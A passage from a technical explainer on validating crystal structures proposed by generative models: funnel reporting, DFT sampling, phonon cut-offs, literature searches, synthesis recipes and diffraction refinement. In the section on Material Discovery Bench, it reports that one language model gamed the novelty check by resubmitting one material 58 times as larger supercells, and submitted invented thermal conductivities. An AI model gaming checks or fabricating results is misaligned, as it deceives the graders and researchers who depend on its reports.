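Passing the filter multiplies the odds that a candidate is real by the ratio of the two rates, 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which here raises them from 1:99 to 18:99. A second filter with the same rates and unrelated errors would multiply them by 18 again, and about 77% of the survivors would be real. But if the second filter makes the same mistakes as the first, perhaps because both use the same potential, the share stays at 15%. A new check therefore helps most when its errors differ from those of the earlier checks.

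The table lists the main checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Error it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reporting | Hidden filtering, stability claims based on few phases | Errors in the scores themselves | Almost nothing |
| DFT on a random sample | Wrong energies from a potential | Missing competing phases, disorder | Computer time |
| Computing missing phases | False stability on a sparse hull | Phases nobody thinks to compute | Computer time, with no clear end |
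| Phonons | Structures resting on an energy saddle | Decomposition into other compounds | Minutes per crystal with a potential, far more with DFT |
| Database and literature search | Known materials counted as new | Unrecorded or wrongly recorded materials | An expert's time |
| Synthesis and diffraction | Materials that don't form as predicted | Structures with nearly identical patterns | Laboratory time and money |

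### Reporting the whole funnel

A success rate means little unless readers know its denominator. *PhononBench* (Han, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested crystals from seven generators for unstable vibrations. It reported stable crystals as a share of those that had relaxed successfully, which separates unstable vibrations from other failures but leaves out crystals discarded earlier. The last column below uses all generated crystals as the denominator instead.

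| Generator | Generated | Left after filtering and relaxation | Stable | Published rate | Share of all generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrystaLLM, small version without prompts | 16,000 | 1,951 | about 280 | 14.3% | 1.8% |
| CrystalFormer | 40,000 | 8,642 | 3,923 | 45.4% | 9.8% |

Both rates are correct, but someone deciding which generator to run needs the last one as well.

A benchmark's denominator can include only the structures that developers submit. Betala and colleagues divide by all submitted structures, but they let developers filter their crystals first and don't require them to submit the model. A group could generate 50,000 crystals and submit the best 2,500. The score would then reflect both the generator and the filter, so the group should report the 50,000 and describe the filter.

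Developers should report validity, uniqueness, novelty and stability rates alongside SUN, because a generator that copies known stable materials can have the same SUN as one that produces new but unstable materials. Repeating the sampling also shows how much of a difference between scores is due to chance. *Composable Crystals*, which presents a generator that combines learned building blocks, draws ten sets of 1,000 crystals and reports the spread. Hu and colleagues also want developers to report the computing budget, the relaxation method and any exposure to test structures through pretrained models.

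They recommend giving simple methods that reuse known structures the same budget as generative models. They compared 12 generative models with a template-substitution program at finding the structure for a given formula. The program solved most of the structures that a generative model solved.

Each stability claim should come with two more numbers. The first is the number of reference phases on or near the hull for the crystal's elements, because stability against three known competing phases is much weaker evidence than stability against thirty. The second is the spread between the energies that different potentials predict. If three potentials put a crystal 0.01 eV per atom below the hull on average but differ by 0.03 eV per atom, their predictions don't show which side of the hull it is on.

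Evaluators usually have all these numbers already, so publishing them costs almost nothing. It exposes weak claims, but it can't correct a wrong energy.

### Checking the energies with DFT

DFT can catch crystals that pass only because a potential underestimates their energy, but evaluators usually check only a sample. *Composable Crystals* (2026) limited DFT to 1,000 crystals sampled from its own model and the strongest baseline because DFT takes so much compute.

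The sample should be random and come from the crystals that passed the score, because that group includes the ones the potential wrongly rated as stable. If DFT confirms 80 of 100, the true rate is probably between 71% and 87%. A SUN of 30% would then fall to about 24% (21% to 26%). A sample of 1,000 with the same result would narrow the range for the confirmation rate to 77% to 82%. Checking some crystals that narrowly failed would also show how many stable ones the potential rejected.

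Hand-picked examples can't provide an error rate. Zhou and colleagues highlight six crystals for which DFT agreed with their potentials. This shows that the potentials can work, but not how often they fail.

Checking a crystal with DFT also doesn't fill gaps in the hull. For OMatG's crystals with sparse hulls, DFT mostly agreed with the potential, but the results didn't show whether the crystals were metastable. Computing the energies of the missing competing phases would fill the gaps.

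Take the earlier A₃B example again, with A₃B at −0.30 eV per atom, or 0.05 below the hull. Someone then computes A₂B and finds an energy of −0.42. Four atoms of A₃B could become three atoms' worth of A₂B and one atom of pure A:

(3 × −0.42 + 1 × 0) ÷ 4 = −0.315 eV per atom.

A₃B now lies 0.015 above the hull. Its own energy was right all along.

Good sources of competing phases are larger databases, element swaps in known crystals of similar composition, and the generator's own output. The search can disprove a claim of stability but can't prove one, because a phase that hasn't been checked might show the crystal to be unstable. It makes sense to start with the crystals with the fewest reference phases and the most attractive properties.

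### Testing for an energy saddle

Relaxation stops when the forces on the atoms vanish. This happens at an energy minimum, but also at a saddle point, where the energy rises in some directions and falls in others. A crystal at a saddle point will change shape after a slight push.

Phonons, the patterns in which a crystal's atoms vibrate together, reveal the difference. For a small displacement u along one pattern, the energy changes by

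ΔE = ½mω²u²,

where m is the effective mass of the moving atoms and ω is the angular frequency. In a valley, ω² is positive for every pattern that distorts the crystal. On a saddle it is negative for at least one, which makes ω imaginary. Software usually prints imaginary frequencies as negative numbers.

Numerical noise can produce small negative frequencies even in a stable crystal, so evaluators have to choose a cut-off. Han and colleagues mainly use −0.1 terahertz (THz). The table shows the share of relaxed crystals that pass at three cut-offs.

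| Generator and training set | −0.001 THz | −0.1 THz | −1.0 THz |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen, MP-20 | 24.6% | 45.1% | 79.2% |
| DiffCSP, MP-20 | 27.2% | 43.9% | 80.3% |
| CrystalFlow, MP-20 | 16.8% | 40.1% | 82.6% |
| CrystalFormer, MP-20 | 11.6% | 15.5% | 30.6% |
| MatterGen, Alex20 (a larger set) | 41.0% | 57.9% | 88.2% |

Each cut-off puts a different MP-20 generator first, so a phonon pass rate without its cut-off is hard to interpret.

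These rates come from the MatterSim potential, which took about 2.4 minutes per structure in a timing test. Han and colleagues compared it with DFT phonon calculations on 120 generated crystals. At a cutoff of −0.1 THz, MatterSim passed 95.4% of the crystals that were stable in DFT, but also 25.8% of those that were unstable. The ratio of these two pass rates is 3.7, compared with 18 in the opening example.

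If those error rates apply to MatterGen's MP-20 output, its 45.1% pass rate corresponds to a true rate of about 28%. This estimate is rough because the published percentages imply a sample of only 66 unstable crystals, which by itself allows a true rate anywhere from about 13% to 36%.

A slower potential, eSEN-30M-OAM, took 16.5 minutes per structure. It passed 88.4% of the stable crystals and 10.6% of the unstable ones, so a stable crystal was 8.3 times as likely to pass. Han and colleagues report a slightly higher accuracy for MatterSim (89.9% compared with 89.0%), but MatterSim's pass rates imply an accuracy of about 83%. For a final shortlist, the slower potential seems worth the extra time.

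DFT isn't fully reliable for phonons either. Han and colleagues cite an earlier test on about 10,000 materials, in which 24% of the crystals that were unstable under one form of DFT were stable under another, common form.

The choice of potential can matter as much as the choice of generator. Of Zhou and colleagues' 50,000 crystals, 13,326 passed a different phonon criterion when tested with CHGNet, 24,165 with MACE and 23,541 with MatterSim. Their room-temperature simulation removed another 4% to 6%, but it lasted only 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A simulation that short can reveal a rapid collapse but not a slow transformation.

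Formation energy can't replace the phonon test. Han and colleagues found that 53.2% of crystals with negative formation energies were dynamically unstable, compared with 66.6% of those with positive ones. A pass rate measured on untargeted output may also overstate how many crystals will pass in a targeted search. When Han and colleagues asked MatterGen for a band gap of 0.5 eV, 41.0% of the crystals passed, but only 19.4% did when they asked for 4.5 eV.

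A failed phonon test doesn't always rule out a material. Cubic barium titanate fails the test in calculations at absolute zero, although it is the compound's normal form above about 120 °C. Researchers can push the atoms along the unstable vibration and relax the crystal again, which sometimes leads to a similar structure that is stable.

### Searching for earlier reports

A basic database lookup takes seconds and should come before any DFT calculations. An expert then needs more time to search for the same material under another description. Searching 55 databases instead of one turned up many more recorded formulas, but even a search of a very large collection can miss a known material if the query is wrong.

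For each shortlisted crystal, the search should cover:

- the exact formula, in any structure
- the same elements in nearby proportions, including disordered entries
- the same structure with chemically similar elements
- papers that the databases leave out

Databases also contain mistakes. According to Juelsholt, the Materials Project lists a rutile form of Ta₂CrO₆ as experimentally verified, although the rutile structure distorts before tantalum reaches that share of the metal. The ICSD doesn't contain this error. An expert should therefore read the original paper before accepting an entry as proof that a material is known. Juelsholt argues that the need for such inspection limits how much generators can speed up discovery. This is true if someone has to inspect every output, but it is much less of a problem for a shortlist of 75.

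### Asking a model to predict the past

A time-split test hides the materials reported after a chosen year and checks whether a model can find them. *Learning the Chronology of Materials Discovery for Synthesizability Prediction* (2026) applies this test to ChronoSyn, a model that ranks compositions by how likely chemists are to make them. For each cut-off year, ChronoSyn learns only from materials reported up to then, and the test counts how many of its high-ranked compositions appeared later. The largest relative differences occurred among the top 100 candidates at later cut-offs, where the statistics were also least certain.

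A short list of candidates gives only a rough estimate of how much better a model is than chance. In a hypothetical case, 1% of all candidates are later reported, and so are 5 of the model's top 100, which is five times the rate expected by chance. Five successes in 100 are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11%, so the model's real success rate could be anywhere from 1.6 to 11 times chance.

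The test fails if later knowledge leaks in. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for search programs with a limited number of energy queries, warns that its versions of MatterGen and OMatG had trained on more data than the test assumes, so they might recall known stable structures. A potential trained on later calculations or a language model trained on later papers can also leak answers. Hu and colleagues suggest a related test that removes whole families of structures from both the training data and any library the program can search.

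Time-split tests also reward a model for predicting what chemists chose to make. A composition that nobody has tried counts as a miss, even if it would form easily. Past discoveries are a poor filter for individual crystals. Rejecting everything outside the known groups on the maps by Nguyen and colleagues would have discarded 48.0% of later experimental discoveries with the 1990 map, 41.9% with the 2000 map and 39.4% with the 2010 map. The maps are better suited to describing a whole list of candidates.

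### Computed materials without workable recipes

Some machine-learning models predict whether a laboratory can make a hypothetical crystal, but they learn mainly from successful syntheses. *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) compares several such models with two physical measures: the crystal's energy relative to the hull, and how strongly the possible reactions favour it over other products. The paper uses successful recipes to set likely limits for both. A crystal outside those limits deserves extra suspicion, even if a synthesis model predicts that it can be made.

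*Material Discovery Bench* shows how far a computed material can be from a workable recipe. Discovered Materials, a startup that searches for chip materials, built the benchmark and reports the results itself. The startup asked seven large language models to find electrical insulators that conduct heat well. A successful material had to be dynamically stable and meet targets for thermal conductivity, dielectric constant and stiffness.

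The models produced more than 500 materials that met the targets and proposed a recipe for each. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria that experts wrote, and the experts also reviewed its grading. The table covers the four models for which the company gives a breakdown.

| Model | Reviewer would not attempt | Could attempt, unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
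| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 43 | 0 | 0 |

Only one recipe in about 500 was plausible, though the counts for Fable 5 and Opus 5 add up to slightly more than the totals the company states.

The grades apply to the recipes, and a skilled chemist might find a better route to some of the materials. Most of the rejected recipes had no reasonable pathway to the desired phase, perhaps because the models are poor at planning syntheses or because many of the materials are hard to make. The company's listed criteria set no limit on energy above hull, so a crystal could pass the stability test and still have a strong tendency to decompose.

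EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) explains that a material counted as "new" if there was no record of anyone depositing it as a thin film under the specified conditions, even if its composition was already known.

The benchmark's novelty check also missed duplicates. In an earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger supercells. Reducing every crystal to its primitive cell would have caught exact copies. In another run, the same model made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, which is a good reason for graders to recalculate every property, as Discovered Materials does.

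The company is trying to make the material with the plausible recipe. It had not reported a successful synthesis as of 20 October 2026, according to EconoTimes.

Discovered Materials says a laboratory run takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars. At $300 each, trying all 585 candidates from the opening example once would cost about $175,000, or $1,950 for each real material, even if every attempt on a real one worked. The second independent filter would cut the cost per real material to about $390. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a material is impossible, since a different temperature or starting ingredient might work.

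### What a powder pattern can show

Chemists usually identify a synthesized powder by the peaks in its X-ray diffraction pattern. The peak positions depend on the unit cell, and the heights depend on which atoms sit where. In a Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.

A good fit shows that the proposed structure is compatible with the data, but another structure may fit equally well. An alloy of equal parts iron and cobalt is a clear example. In the ordered version, iron sits at the corners of a cube and cobalt at the centre, like caesium and chlorine in caesium chloride. In the disordered version, the two metals share both sites at random. Only the ordered version produces certain extra peaks, and their strength depends on the difference between the atoms' electron counts:

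- Iron and cobalt: (27 − 26)² ÷ (27 + 26)² = 0.04% of the strength of the ordinary peaks
- Caesium and chlorine: (55 − 17)² ÷ (55 + 17)² = 28%

These figures ignore smaller effects that vary with angle. X-rays would easily reveal the order in caesium chloride, but the extra peaks of the iron–cobalt alloy would usually disappear into the background, so a good fit to the ordered structure would not show that the alloy is ordered. Neutrons can help because they scatter from nuclei and can distinguish many elements that are neighbours in the periodic table.

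The refined numbers can also compensate for each other's errors, as in the original fit to MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆, where displacement parameters of zero may have distorted the composition. If two elements with Z₁ and Z₂ electrons share a site, its scattering strength is roughly

[xZ₁ + (1 − x)Z₂] × exp(−Bs²),

where x is the first element's share of the site (its occupancy), B is the displacement parameter and s increases with the scattering angle.

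Suppose the two elements have 40 and 20 electrons, each fills half the site, and B is 0.5 Å². At s = 0.5 per Å, the strength is 30 × 0.88 = 26.5. A fit that wrongly sets B to zero needs x = 0.32 to match this, so the heavier element appears to fill 32% of the site instead of 50%. At s = 0.1 per Å, the same fit would need x = 0.49. No single composition matches both peaks, so the software returns a compromise composition, and the overall fit may still look respectable.

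Before accepting a structure, a referee should check these values:

- **Occupancies** should come from the data, with uncertainties, and not simply repeat the prediction. Together with any leftover ingredients, they should account for what went into the furnace. They should also imply plausible charges.
- **Displacement parameters** should be positive and of a realistic size, and similar atoms should have similar values. Changing them within reasonable limits should barely change the composition.

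The referee should also ask for a fit of the closest known disordered phase to the same data, and for a separate chemical analysis if the novelty depends on the exact composition.

These checks need only the raw pattern, the refinement file and a description of the instrument. MatterGen's developers published the pattern and the refinement file, so Juelsholt could reanalyse their sample without making it again.
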